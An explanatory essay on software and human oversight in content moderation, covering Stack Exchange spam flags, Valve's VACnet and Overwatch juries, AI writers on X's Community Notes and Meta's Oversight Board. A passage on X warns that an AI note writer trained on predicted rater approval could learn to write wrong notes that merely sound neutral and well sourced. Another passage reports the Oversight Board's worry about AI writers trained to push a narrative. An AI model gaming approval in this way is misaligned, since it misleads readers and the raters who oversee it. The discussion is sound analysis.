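| Period | Flags needed for deletion | Flags from Charcoal's software | Flags from the company's software | Human flags needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| From February 2017 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
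| 2018 to 2020, clearest cases | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Early 2025 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Since October 2025, if the post resembles recent spam | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the result of a system that Stack Exchange's own staff built. It compares every new post with the last 100 posts deleted as spam on the same site and the last 500 across the network. Stack Overflow (2026) explains that the software turns each post into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists for two posts point in the same direction. If a post is considerably similar to recent spam, the software casts an ordinary flag. If it is almost identical, the software moves to automatic execution by casting a binding flag, which deletes the post no matter how many other flags it has.

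Before the launch, a user warned that an ordinary flag from this system could combine with SmokeDetector's to delete a post immediately, bypassing Charcoal's limit. Stack Exchange (2025) kept the design in its announcement, and a staff member replied that the team had discussed the overlap at length and was comfortable with instant deletion if both systems were confident. Charcoal's limit still restricted Charcoal, but it no longer guaranteed that a person took part. A rule requiring at least one human flag would have kept that guarantee even after a second program was added.

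The company's ordinary flags are also much less reliable than Charcoal's. In a test across the network, Stack Exchange found that its software would have cast 99 ordinary flags, 33 of them on posts that were not spam. The company reports an error rate of about 25% because it includes 34 binding flags in the total, but the rate for ordinary flags alone is one in three. The company considers these mistakes harmless because a moderator can dismiss the flag, but a mistaken flag is not harmless on a post that already has three. The two systems may also share mistakes, since SmokeDetector's flags help delete the posts that the company's software uses for comparison.

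None of the 34 binding flags would have been wrong. That is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could easily be several percent.

In December 2025, the company added a machine-learning model to Super User with the consent of the site's moderators. The model casts an ordinary flag at 80% confidence and a binding one at 90%. During the first days of the trial, its binding flags deleted 30 of the site's 50 spam posts without human involvement, again with no known mistakes.

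Stack Exchange had trouble finding reliable examples to train the model on. At first, it counted any deleted post with a successful spam flag as spam. It then found that moderators sometimes respond to such a flag with an ordinary deletion, because they want the post gone without penalizing its author as a spammer. Removing these posts from the training data made the model more accurate.

### How mistakes come to light

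A wrongful spam deletion can harm an author beyond the loss of one post, because the company's filters use it as evidence for blocking an internet address. Several Charcoal volunteers review every post that the software flags. If one decides a post isn't spam, an alert appears in chat, and the volunteers ask the account holders to withdraw their flags or ask a moderator to step in.

Any Charcoal member or moderator can halt all automatic flagging with one command, and only an administrator can restart it. They needed this command in 2018, when a fault caused the software to cast six flags on one Stack Overflow post, enough to delete it without human help. Volunteers noticed in less than a minute and stopped the system for several hours. The post was spam, so the fault did no harm, but a limit on software can fail if the software that enforces it is faulty.

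SmokeDetector also checks on Charcoal's human members. Charcoal's *Auto Mod Flags* describes an alert for posts that members flagged as spam and later reclassified, but that were still deleted. A moderator then checks whether the spam flags were justified. This happens about once every ten days across the network.

If the company's software deletes a post, a notice explains that the post was highly similar to recent spam. Stack Exchange's *What does it mean if my post was deleted* tells authors to flag the post for a moderator, who can restore it. Moderators have a page listing every automatic flag. As of December 2025, other users could not see it, so Charcoal's volunteers, who have more practice than almost anyone at spotting spam, could not use it to look for wrongful deletions.

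The two systems differ in who must answer for a mistake. Charcoal holds account owners responsible for every flag their accounts cast, including automatic ones, and moderators can act against owners whose flags are bad. In Bovens's terms, the owner is the actor and the moderators are the forum. But an owner who never saw the post can explain only the flagging condition they chose months earlier. In a list of objections and replies, thesecretmaster answered the complaint that nobody holds these users responsible with "Ehhhh.... it's opt-in for those users". The company's binding flags have no such owner, and the company has to answer for them.

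### Counter-Strike's juries

In *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a shooting game made by Valve, software referred cases to players but did not vote on them. Some players cheated with programs that aimed for them or let them see opponents through walls. Valve's conventional anti-cheat system, VAC, looked for such programs while they were running. To catch cheaters that VAC missed, Valve created Overwatch, in which experienced players watched recordings of suspects and judged whether they had cheated.

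At first, the cases came from players' reports. According to Harvard's *Valve using machine learning and deep learning to catch cheaters on CS:GO*, an essay citing Valve's Counter-Strike blog, 15–30% of Overwatch cases ended in a conviction. Players often report opponents who have merely beaten them, so the jurors spent most of their time on people they did not convict.

Valve then built VACnet, a neural network that looked for signs of cheating in how people played. GDC Vault's *Robocalypse Now*, the summary of a 2018 talk by Valve's John McDonald, says VACnet needed no monitoring software on players' computers, which made it hard for cheaters to attack. VACnet referred suspects to Overwatch, where jurors still gave the verdict. In PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*, McDonald said jurors convicted in 80–95% of VACnet's cases, while the rate for cases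 from players was "very low".

If jurors have time for 1,000 cases, a conviction rate of 20% gives 200 convictions and a rate of 90% gives 900. VACnet therefore produced far more convictions from the same amount of volunteer work. The rates don't show how many cheaters VACnet missed. They also don't show how many convictions were correct, because the jury's verdict was the only measure of guilt.

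#### Verdicts as training data

Valve also used the verdicts as labels to train VACnet. Recordings of convicted players became examples of cheating, from which VACnet learned which players to refer next, and Valve retrained it as new verdicts came in. *Anti Cheat Deep Dive*, a summary of the talk by the games-hosting company Edgegap, argues that Valve could safely reveal VACnet's existence because, if cheaters changed their methods, jurors would recognise the new ones and VACnet would learn them from the verdicts.

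That works only if the new kind of cheating reaches a jury. VACnet would tend to refer cases like those in its training data, a problem Lykouris and Weng describe for moderation generally. Valve avoided this by keeping player reports as a second source of cases. Reported cases had a low conviction rate, but they could include cheats that VACnet could not yet detect.

Player reports can't correct a mistake that jurors keep making. If jurors often convicted honest players with exceptionally fast reactions, VACnet would learn to refer more players like them, the jurors would convict those too, and the conviction rate would rise as the system became less fair. To detect this, Valve would need cases in which it knew the answer from other evidence. It could use recordings of players VAC had caught running a cheat, and of honest players in matches on supervised computers. Mixing these into the jurors'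 cases would test both the jurors and VACnet.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* reports that a player known as 2Eggs trained a program, HestiaNet, on earlier convictions and used it to judge Overwatch cases. Of the 14,782 cases it reviewed over two years, 14,515 ended in a ban. A juror who convicted everyone would have agreed with the outcome in 80–95% of VACnet's cases, so HestiaNet's record is less impressive than it sounds. If Valve used HestiaNet's verdicts for training, VACnet was learning partly from a program that had itself learned from juries.

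Valve replaced the game with *Counter-Strike 2* in 2023 and launched it without Overwatch's public juries. The new game has VAC Live, which executes its decisions automatically and can end a match as soon as it detects a cheater. Little is public about whether people review those decisions.

### A limit on votes or a jury

Under Charcoal's limit, software can cast some of the flags needed to reach a verdict, but a person has to complete it. When three of the four required flags have already been cast, the person who adds the last one may spend two seconds on it. Overwatch jurors had to watch a recording and could acquit, so even high confidence from VACnet did not bring a conviction closer unless jurors trusted its referrals too much. X similarly lets AI write notes, but raters decide which ones readers see.

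A jury is slow, though, and most spam doesn't need one. Anyone can recognise an advertisement for a loan helpline at a glance. It does harm while it is visible, and a moderator can restore a post that was wrongly deleted. A ban for cheating is harder to undo and depends on evidence that takes time to watch. It makes sense to require more human judgement for a ban than for deleting an advertisement.

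A site could also make the same distinction among its own users. In the discussion of Stack Exchange's new system, one participant suggested leaving the rare spam from established accounts to people, since the large waves come from new accounts. This would protect members with a record of useful posts, with almost no drawback. It would not help an honest newcomer whose first post resembled recent spam. That person would have to find the notice and ask a moderator to review the post.

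## Community Notes on X: AI writes notes and users decide which are shown

X, formerly Twitter, lets software write notes for its Community Notes program but not rate them, whereas software on Stack Exchange can cast some or all of the flags that delete a post. Community Notes began in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note under the post only if the ratings satisfy a published scoring rule.

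Each proposed note is a recommendation, and volunteer raters vote on whether to show it. A note leaves the post in place, so a bad note does less damage than a wrongful deletion. Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes alongside people, and one built by X's operator soon became the platform's most productive note writer.

### How ratings become a decision

A rater can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply added up the votes, the political camp with more raters could publish whatever it liked. X's program looks instead for agreement among people who usually disagree, a method known as bridging. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the rule as an equation that predicts each rating:

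**rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ**

- **μ** is the baseline, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- **iᵤ** is the rater's own term. It is high for someone who likes almost every note, so that person's approval counts for less.
- **iₙ** is the note's own term, also called its helpfulness score.
- **fᵤ** and **fₙ** are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two match and negative if they clash.

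The program finds the values that bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones. It has no information about anyone's politics and estimates viewpoints from how people rated other notes. On X, these estimates closely follow the division between left and right. The product of the two viewpoints accounts for the support a note gets from its own side, and X shows the note only if the note's remaining term, iₙ, is high enough.

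Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Fifteen have a viewpoint of +1 and five have a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.2, each rater's own term is 0, and a note needs a score of at least 0.4. All of these numbers are invented.

All fifteen people in the larger group call the first note helpful, and all five in the smaller group call it unhelpful. The equation gives 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 for the larger group and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0 for the smaller one. Adding the two gives 0.4 + 2iₙ = 1, so the note's score, iₙ, is 0.3, and X doesn't show the note.

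Twelve people in the larger group and three in the smaller one rate the second note helpful. The group averages are 0.8 and 0.6, so 0.4 + 2iₙ = 1.4 and the score is 0.5.

| | Helpful, larger group | Helpful, smaller group | Total helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 15 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| Second note | 12 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 15 of 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |

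Each note has the support of 75% of raters, but only the second has support from both groups. In this simplified version, a hundred more supporters from the larger group would not raise the first note's score, because that group's average is already 1. This scoring also makes a note easy to block. If all five people in the smaller group had rejected the second note, its score would have fallen to 0.2.

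The real program estimates every term at once, from all the ratings in the system. It also pulls each note's score towards zero, so that a few enthusiastic ratings aren't enough. This is roughly like adding a few imaginary raters who always vote for a score of zero. With four of them, a note whose real ratings all point to 0.5 would score 0.36 after ten ratings and 0.42 after twenty, so it would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

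A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will show it and at least five before the program can classify it as not helpful. Otherwise, its status is "needs more ratings", and most notes keep that status.

### Admission and quotas for AI writers

X announced its interface for AI writers in July 2025 and admitted the first AI writer on 2 September. Anyone can build one, but it needs its own X account with a verified email address and phone number. According to X's developer documentation, *Community Notes*, a program can use the interface to fetch eligible posts, have a draft evaluated and submit a note.

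A new writer starts with drafts that no rater sees. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe three automatic checks on its latest 50 drafts:

- At least 95% must have links that work.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- A model called ClaimOpinion scores each draft on whether raters are likely to find it helpful, judging by whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the drafts must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has shown in the past, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

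These requirements are modest, and none of them tests whether a note is true. A link can work even if the page doesn't support the note. Of the 65 accounts that had begun the process, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. Another 13 never submitted 50 drafts, 15 passed but never published anything, and 32 published notes for people to rate.

After admission, the account can submit only a limited number of notes each day. The limit depends mainly on its hit rate, which is the number of notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by all the notes counted. If raters found 16 of 100 counted notes helpful and 6 unhelpful, and left 78 undecided, the hit rate is 10%.

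| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the quota by ten. If raters reject three of the last five notes on which they reached a decision, the account can submit only five notes a day, and if they reject eight of the last ten, only two. Human writers would do badly under this system. Among their notes that have reached a decision or received at least ten ratings, raters approve 10.4% and reject 9.0%, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%.

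The quota encourages writers to be selective, but it also gives them a reason to avoid controversial claims. An accurate note on such a claim may get 50 ratings, split along party lines, and remain undecided. This lowers the writer's hit rate just as a dull or pointless note would. Correcting fake celebrity photos is a better way to get a large quota.

### From a post to a note

AI writers choose posts from four feeds, the largest of which contains about 24,000 posts a day. Suppose someone posts a photo of an old flood and claims it shows last night's storm. If a reader replies by asking Grok, X's AI chatbot, whether this is true, that can be enough to put the post in the largest feed. If more readers use X's button for requesting a note, the post moves into smaller feeds, down to one with about 430 posts a day. New AI writers can use only the smallest feed and must earn access to the others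 through their record.

The most active writer is the Community Writer, built by X's operator, SpaceXAI. It first uses a model to predict whether X will ever show a note on a post, based on the post's text, its author's history and people's responses. If that seems likely enough, two versions of Grok, one of them specially trained on Community Notes data, research the post and draft up to three notes each. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version, and further models then try to weed out notes that raters would reject. One compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. Another checks screenshots of the post and the cited source, and for the flood photo it would require the source to contain exactly the same picture.

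Over 28 days in June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts, of which the first model kept 116,649. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of these and submitted notes for 8,981, so people rated its notes on only about one in 76 of the posts in the feed. X eventually showed notes on 946 posts.

After submitting a note, the Community Writer checks the note's ratings every minute. A deletion model predicts whether the note can still succeed, based on the number of positive and negative ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints. After three or four ratings, the Community Writer deletes the note if the model predicts with very high confidence that it can't succeed. After five or more, the required confidence is lower. Deleted notes still count against the writer's quota.

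This is a mild form of automatic execution, since the program withdraws only its own proposals. It also saves volunteers from reading notes that would never be shown. But three people can't represent the range of viewpoints that bridging is supposed to include, and a deleted note never gets the later ratings that would reveal a mistake. Miller and colleagues tested the model on past notes. X could check it continuously by leaving up a small random sample of the notes marked for deletion.

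### The operator's figures

In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for display. Its notes received 55% of all views of approved notes but only 22% of the ratings. These figures come from Miller and colleagues, who all worked on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and were therefore measuring the success of their own product. The company has published the program's code, and much of the underlying data is public, so outsiders can check at least part of the work.

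By these figures, the Community Writer produced almost four times as many shown notes per rating as all other writers combined. This is partly because the program looks for posts on which a note is likely to succeed, whereas people write about whatever they like, including posts that hardly anyone will see. It is also partly because the deletion model stops the ratings early. The comparison doesn't show that the program would do better than human writers if both had to write about the same posts.

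The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with contributing to the increase, which seems right given how many notes they write, but the total doesn't show how many notes people would have written without them. Among posts with a shown note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI's note, liked it and felt no need to write another. Some may have, but others may never have noticed the post, or may have stopped writing because an AI had always written a note before they could. Li and colleagues had identified this loss of motivation as a risk before the first AI writer started.

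On 30% of posts with a shown note, only people had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues found that human notes often did well on fast-moving stories and topics that needed more cultural awareness.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in data that ran to March 2026. The interface is open, and academics and independent developers run some of these accounts, but the operator's program contributes most of the AI notes. X's terms forbid developers from using its content to train a large general-purpose model, while SpaceXAI trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data. Competitors may therefore be unable to copy one of the Community Writer's main advantages.

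SpaceXAI says the Community Writer is subject to the same quota as everyone else. In June, however, it submitted notes on about 1,340 new posts a day, while the limit for one account is 500. It runs several accounts, which the company says allows it to test new features without disrupting the main system. The quota therefore limits each account but not the total number of notes that one operator can ask volunteers to rate.

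### The supply of ratings

Software can write notes much faster than people can rate them. An account that submits 500 notes a day needs at least 5,000 ratings a day, or ten per note, for every note to have a realistic chance of being shown. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. These notes remained undecided more because too few volunteers rated them than because volunteers rejected them.

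More notes could make this worse, a danger Li and colleagues call rater overload. If volunteers spread the same number of ratings over twice as many notes, fewer notes reach ten ratings. Because scores are pulled towards zero, a good note with few ratings also scores lower than an equally good one with many. X's main defences are the quota and the deletion model. The Community Writer uses a low share of ratings, which suggests that these defences help.

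Li and colleagues suggest two other ways to save raters' attention. Software could take a note that raters had approved for one post and attach it to others that make the same claim. Each rating would cover more posts, but a note that suits a false headline may make no sense under a joke about that headline, and nobody would have voted on that second use. Raters could also have AI assistants, such as one program that argues against a note and another that argues for it. Raters might catch more errors, but they might also start to follow whichever program argued better, and software would then influence the vote as well as the writing.

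### A field test against human notes

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares AI and human notes without depending on X's own program. Li and Bakker both work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, though they had also co-written the 2025 proposal with X staff. They built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used one language model to search for evidence and another to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. They compared its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

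X showed a smaller share of the AI's notes (13.07%) than of the human ones (18.02%). But the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI's. Because of how the scoring rule treats notes with few ratings, the AI was at a disadvantage regardless of how well its notes were written.

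Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Of the AI's notes, 2.40% would have scored high enough to be shown, compared with 1.89% of the human notes. That difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the AI would get more notes shown under equal conditions. Both percentages are low because the method discards most of the ratings.

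Ratings were also close when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating in 71% of these comparisons, preferred the AI note in 15.8%, and preferred the human note in 13.2%.

Individual ratings favoured the AI more clearly, but its advantage varied with the raters' politics. On the 0-to-1 scale, the advantage was about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. X shows a note only if it appeals to both sides, so an advantage mostly on one side matters less than the average suggests.

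When explaining their ratings, raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). But when they criticised a note, they said the post hadn't needed one in 36.6% of cases for AI notes and 25.7% for human notes. The AI tended to fact-check jokes, satire and opinions. It also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated images and videos, which it lacked the tools to detect. All AI notes carry a label, which may have influenced some raters.

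### Notes that people and AI revise together

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and people suggest improvements. An experienced note writer starts the process by flagging a post. Raters then judge the draft as usual and can add a comment, such as "the photo is from 2019" or "this is obviously a joke". Grok may publish a new version based on the comments, which people then rate.

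*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. The last version of a note generally scored higher than the first, and notes that went through more versions improved more, although their scores often fell between versions.

X showed few collaborative notes. Only 1.8% of them reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. The 1.8% may count every version of a note separately, which would understate their success rate. But even if each successful version belonged to a different post, only about 3% of the posts would have ended up with a collaborative note.

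These rates differ from Li and Bakker's, where human notes did better than AI notes before any correction. This is probably because Li and Bakker looked only at posts that users had flagged as misleading, while De and colleagues included all the notes that people wrote, many on posts with little traffic.

A lack of ratings was a large part of the problem. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters across all versions, while the median was 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Each new version also starts with no ratings. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some earlier ratings and notifying people when a note they rated has changed. Carrying over ratings needs care, because a rater who approved of one version may not approve of the next.

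Collaborative notes were still useful on posts that other writers ignored. More than three quarters of the posts had no other proposed note.

In this arrangement, people make recommendations in comments and the software selects which to use. De and colleagues had language models sort 10,458 comments by type and check which ones Grok adopted. Grok used 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the suggestions about wording or format, but 1.2% of comments expressing a value judgement and 4% of those objecting to AI in Community Notes. There is good reason to ignore comments that only express dislike of a politician. But Grok also seldom acted on comments about whether a post needed a note at all, which made up 21.4% of the total. When it did, the next version's score rose about as much as it did after Grok accepted a challenge to the facts. This is a correlation across only 285 revisions,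 but it fits Li and Bakker's finding that AI writers are weakest at recognizing when a post doesn't need a note.

### Whether users keep control

X announced AI writers with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge," according to PC Gamer's *X's latest terrible idea allows AI chatbots to propose Community Notes*. Li and colleagues make the same claim, arguing that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, so it doesn't matter much who drafts them.

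Much evidence supports the view that users decide which notes are shown. No AI can officially vote, and X shows a note only if people of different viewpoints approve it. Most proposed notes never get that approval. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the results, which Reddit and Stack Exchange members cannot do with their company's AI models. Users can also influence what the AI works on by requesting notes, and anyone enrolled as a writer can still write a note on a post that the AI has skipped.

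Users vote only after software has chosen the posts, drafted notes and discarded most of the drafts. In the largest feed, the Community Writer rejected about 88% of the posts for which it had written a draft. The feed included 73.4% of the posts on which raters approved a human's note, but only 55.8% remained after the Community Writer's first filter. The filter therefore discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed on which people wanted a note. X can count these posts because human writers covered them, and it could no longer detect such omissions if those writers gave up.

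The filters also change how votes are used. A person who writes a note decides what readers ought to know and then finds out whether others agree, whereas the Community Writer starts by predicting agreement, using models trained on earlier votes. Li and colleagues propose taking this further with a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would predict how different types of raters would respond to a draft, estimate its score, and reward the writing program for raising that score.

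A program trained in this way learns to write notes that people approve of. These will usually be accurate and well sourced, but the program is rewarded for approval even when they are not. Li and colleagues warn that such a program might become very good at writing notes that sound neutral and well researched but are wrong. They also expect it to be pushed towards bland, inoffensive notes. Raters would find the program's notes hard to resist, because it would have learned from their past judgements what convinces them.

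Nobody can tell from the June figures whether this has happened, because Miller and colleagues measure success by approval. They cite earlier research that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. Independent fact-checkers could test the accuracy of AI notes by examining a random sample of those X has shown and following each link to see whether it supports the claim. They should also sample drafts that the filters rejected, because these would include accurate notes that the software predicted people would dislike.

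Users also have no vote on the rules. X decides how high a score must be, how the quota works and when a post enters a feed, and SpaceXAI decides what its own writer rejects or deletes. X's slogan is therefore accurate about who makes the final decision on each note, but much less accurate about who determines which notes people get to decide on, and it becomes less accurate as software writes a larger share of them.

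### The Oversight Board's criticisms

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used X's published algorithm to build its own version of Community Notes and introduced it in the United States when it ended professional fact-checking there. It then asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation, how to choose countries for an expansion. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published on 26 March 2026, the Board found that notes can support free expression because they add information without removing anything, but doubted that they can be a platform's main response to harmful misinformation.

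The Oversight Board had little data from Meta and relied mostly on research about X, which it admits may not apply to Meta. It also did not evaluate how well Meta's program works in the United States. Its main criticisms, subject to these limits, concern speed, numbers, the scoring rule and manipulation.

The opinion cites a study of X up to January 2025, in which 8.3% of proposed notes became visible, after an average delay of 26 hours. In another study, the delay was 65.7 hours. Meta reported in September 2025 that it published about 6% of notes. During the 2024 riots that followed the Southport attack in Britain, five accounts that spread false information collected over 430 million views with 1,060 posts, one of which received a note.

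The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites a comparison by Angie Drobnic Holan, who heads an international network of fact-checkers. Meta published around 900 notes in the program's first six months in the United States. Over the same period in the European Union, it used fact-checkers' work to label about 35 million Facebook posts. These numbers don't measure the same kind of work, because one fact-check can probably produce labels on thousands of copies of the same claim.

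AI writers could reduce these problems on X, because most of the evidence in the opinion predates AI writers. But they can't remove the problems entirely, because people still have to find and rate a note after an AI submits it, and half of the posts in X's largest feed were already more than three hours old in June 2026.

The scoring rule gives each person one viewpoint number, so it can represent only one division in a society. An expert told the Oversight Board that the algorithm finds whichever division best explains the ratings. In some countries, that division could be people's feelings about a football star rather than the conflict that leads to violence. The rule can also reward shared prejudice. In the earlier example, if 80% of each group approved of a note that insulted a small minority, the note would score 0.6 and X would show it. Members of the minority could object, but there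 might be too few of them among the raters to change the result.

Some experts replied that the algorithm was meant to find limited areas of agreement, not to describe every division, and that such agreement can be useful even in a society with many conflicts. Others said that a version with several viewpoint numbers is technically possible. It would protect more groups from being outvoted but would probably publish even fewer notes, because each note would need support from more kinds of people.

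**Manipulation.** The opinion cites research in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress a helpful note. This is possible because, under bridging, one side alone can block a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes what appears to be such a case. A note on X about a false claim involving Jacqueline Kennedy was rated helpful within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status about a day later. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals. On Meta's platforms, a published note's status can change for two weeks, which leaves plenty of time for a campaign.

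The Oversight Board expects AI to make these attacks easier by helping a few people create and run many accounts. It also warns that someone could train an AI note writer to favour a political narrative while sounding neutral. If most AI note writers rely on similar models, the Board adds, their notes may crowd out minority views.

Meta automatically makes some posts less prominent in the list its volunteer raters see if its software flags them as possible violations of other rules and nobody has checked them yet. Meta says this protects volunteers from harmful material. The Oversight Board points out that these may be the posts that most need a note.

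While the Oversight Board was still preparing its opinion, Meta said it had found no coordinated manipulation so far and had no plans to admit AI writers. Volunteers may use AI to help with a note, but a person must submit it and counts as its author. This rule lets Meta trace each note to a person, though that person could still paste in whatever a chatbot produced. On X, by contrast, an AI account may submit hundreds of notes a day that nobody has read.

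In its formal reply, *Community Notes PAO*, last updated on 5 June 2026, Meta says it is implementing the recommendation "in part". The Oversight Board had asked for a report every six months on how Meta weighed the risks in each country. Meta agreed to provide updates and consider the suggested criteria, but it didn't commit to that schedule, to leaving out any particular kind of country, or to changing the scoring rule.

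The opinion also points out that people on Meta's platforms can't appeal against a note on their post, although they could appeal against a fact-checker's label. Meta has said it is exploring a way to request more ratings. More ratings might help if too few people rated the note the first time, but not if the raters misunderstood the post, because its author couldn't explain it to them.

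## Meta and its Oversight Board: human review after automated enforcement

On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta writes the rules, sets the thresholds and hires the people who decide individual cases, so it is both the operator and the governing board. The Oversight Board reviews a small number of decisions that Meta has already carried out. Its role resembles that of the independent auditors in the Assistive AI framework, except that it can overturn the decisions it examines. It sets no rules, and Meta's software does not send it recommendations or need its approval to act.

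### How a case reaches the Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved the Board's creation in 2018, and it began accepting cases in October 2020. A user whose post Meta has removed must first appeal to the company. If Meta upholds the removal, the user can appeal to the Board, which chooses which cases to hear. Since 2021, users have also been able to ask the Board to remove someone else's post after Meta has refused to. Meta can also refer difficult cases to the Board.

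The Board upholds or overturns Meta's decision about the post. Its ruling is binding, so it can require Meta to restore a post the company removed. Meta must also assess whether it can treat identical posts in a similar context the same way. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and how the company enforces them, including changes to the program that removed the post. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, these recommendations are not binding, but the company has committed to answering each one publicly within 60 days.

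Meta pays for the Board. It first put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. Social Media Today reports that Meta later considered abandoning the project, then provided another $13 million to keep the Board running through at least 2028.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a killing by the police, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. The cartoon imitated the crest of the national police but showed three officers beating someone on the ground. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how Meta came to remove the comment 16 months later.

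Meta keeps collections of images that it calls Media Matching Service banks. After reviewers decide that an image belongs in a bank, software converts it into a hash, a string of data that identifies the image, and looks for the same image elsewhere. Depending on how Meta has set up the bank, the software can delete the matching posts, put a warning screen over them or leave them alone. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts.

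Meta mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta said that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank. If the reviewers followed that procedure, both made the same mistake. In January 2022, the software found the comment and removed it. Only three people had viewed it, and none had reported it.

The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason, saying that the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

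The bank had removed the same cartoon from other users' posts too. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won. But each successful appeal restored only one post and left the cartoon in the bank, just as the moderator who restored the "europoor" joke on Reddit left the filter unchanged. Meta had a system that was supposed to prevent this, and the successful appeals set off an alert to its engineers at around the time the comment disappeared. A month later, the cartoon was still in the bank, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams that could remove it.

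The user who appealed to the Board was apparently one of the five whose earlier appeals to Meta had failed. The other 210 had their posts restored and had nothing left to appeal, so the Board would never receive the cases that best showed the fault. It learned about them by asking Meta, which answered 24 of the Board's 26 questions fully and two partially, including one about error rates.

Meta restored the comment about a month after removing it, once the Board had selected the case. It also reversed all the other removals of the cartoon and the resulting penalties. The Board formally overturned the removal decision on 15 September 2022. Because Meta had already restored the content, the ruling mattered mainly for its explanation and recommendations.

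Meta told the Board how many posts the bank had wrongly removed but barred it from publishing the total. The 98% success rate covers only people who appealed, and many more may not have. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) had pointed out in a public comment on the case that Meta disclosed little about the bank.

#### What Meta changed

The Board made three recommendations. Meta responded to them in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023.

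| The Board's recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Reassess banked images if many users appeal and many of them win | Accepted in part, with each bank moving at its own pace |
| Limit the time between flagging a banked image for review and removing it | Agreed to set standards for every bank, but not the same one for all |
| Publish how often acceptable images end up in the banks, for each rule | Refused, because the figures could confuse people without more context |

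The most promising change is what Meta calls an "appeals circuit breaker". If a few users successfully appeal against removals of the same image, and a reasonable share of all the appeals succeed, the software stops acting on that image until someone has reviewed it again. Pausing removals of the cartoon after ten appeals might have prevented most of the later removals. The breaker would have helped less if the bank had searched years of old posts in one sweep, because the removals would then have come before the appeals.

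There is good evidence that Meta corrected the case, but not that it corrected the system. In 2023, some teams already had the circuit breaker, Meta expected more to adopt it, and another tool was in early testing. Meta's reply contains no figures comparing the banks' mistakes before and after the changes. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* separates changes demonstrated by published information from changes that Meta only reports. Meta's reply could support only a finding that it had reported progress, and Meta refused to publish the error rates that might have proved more.

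### From human reviewers to language models

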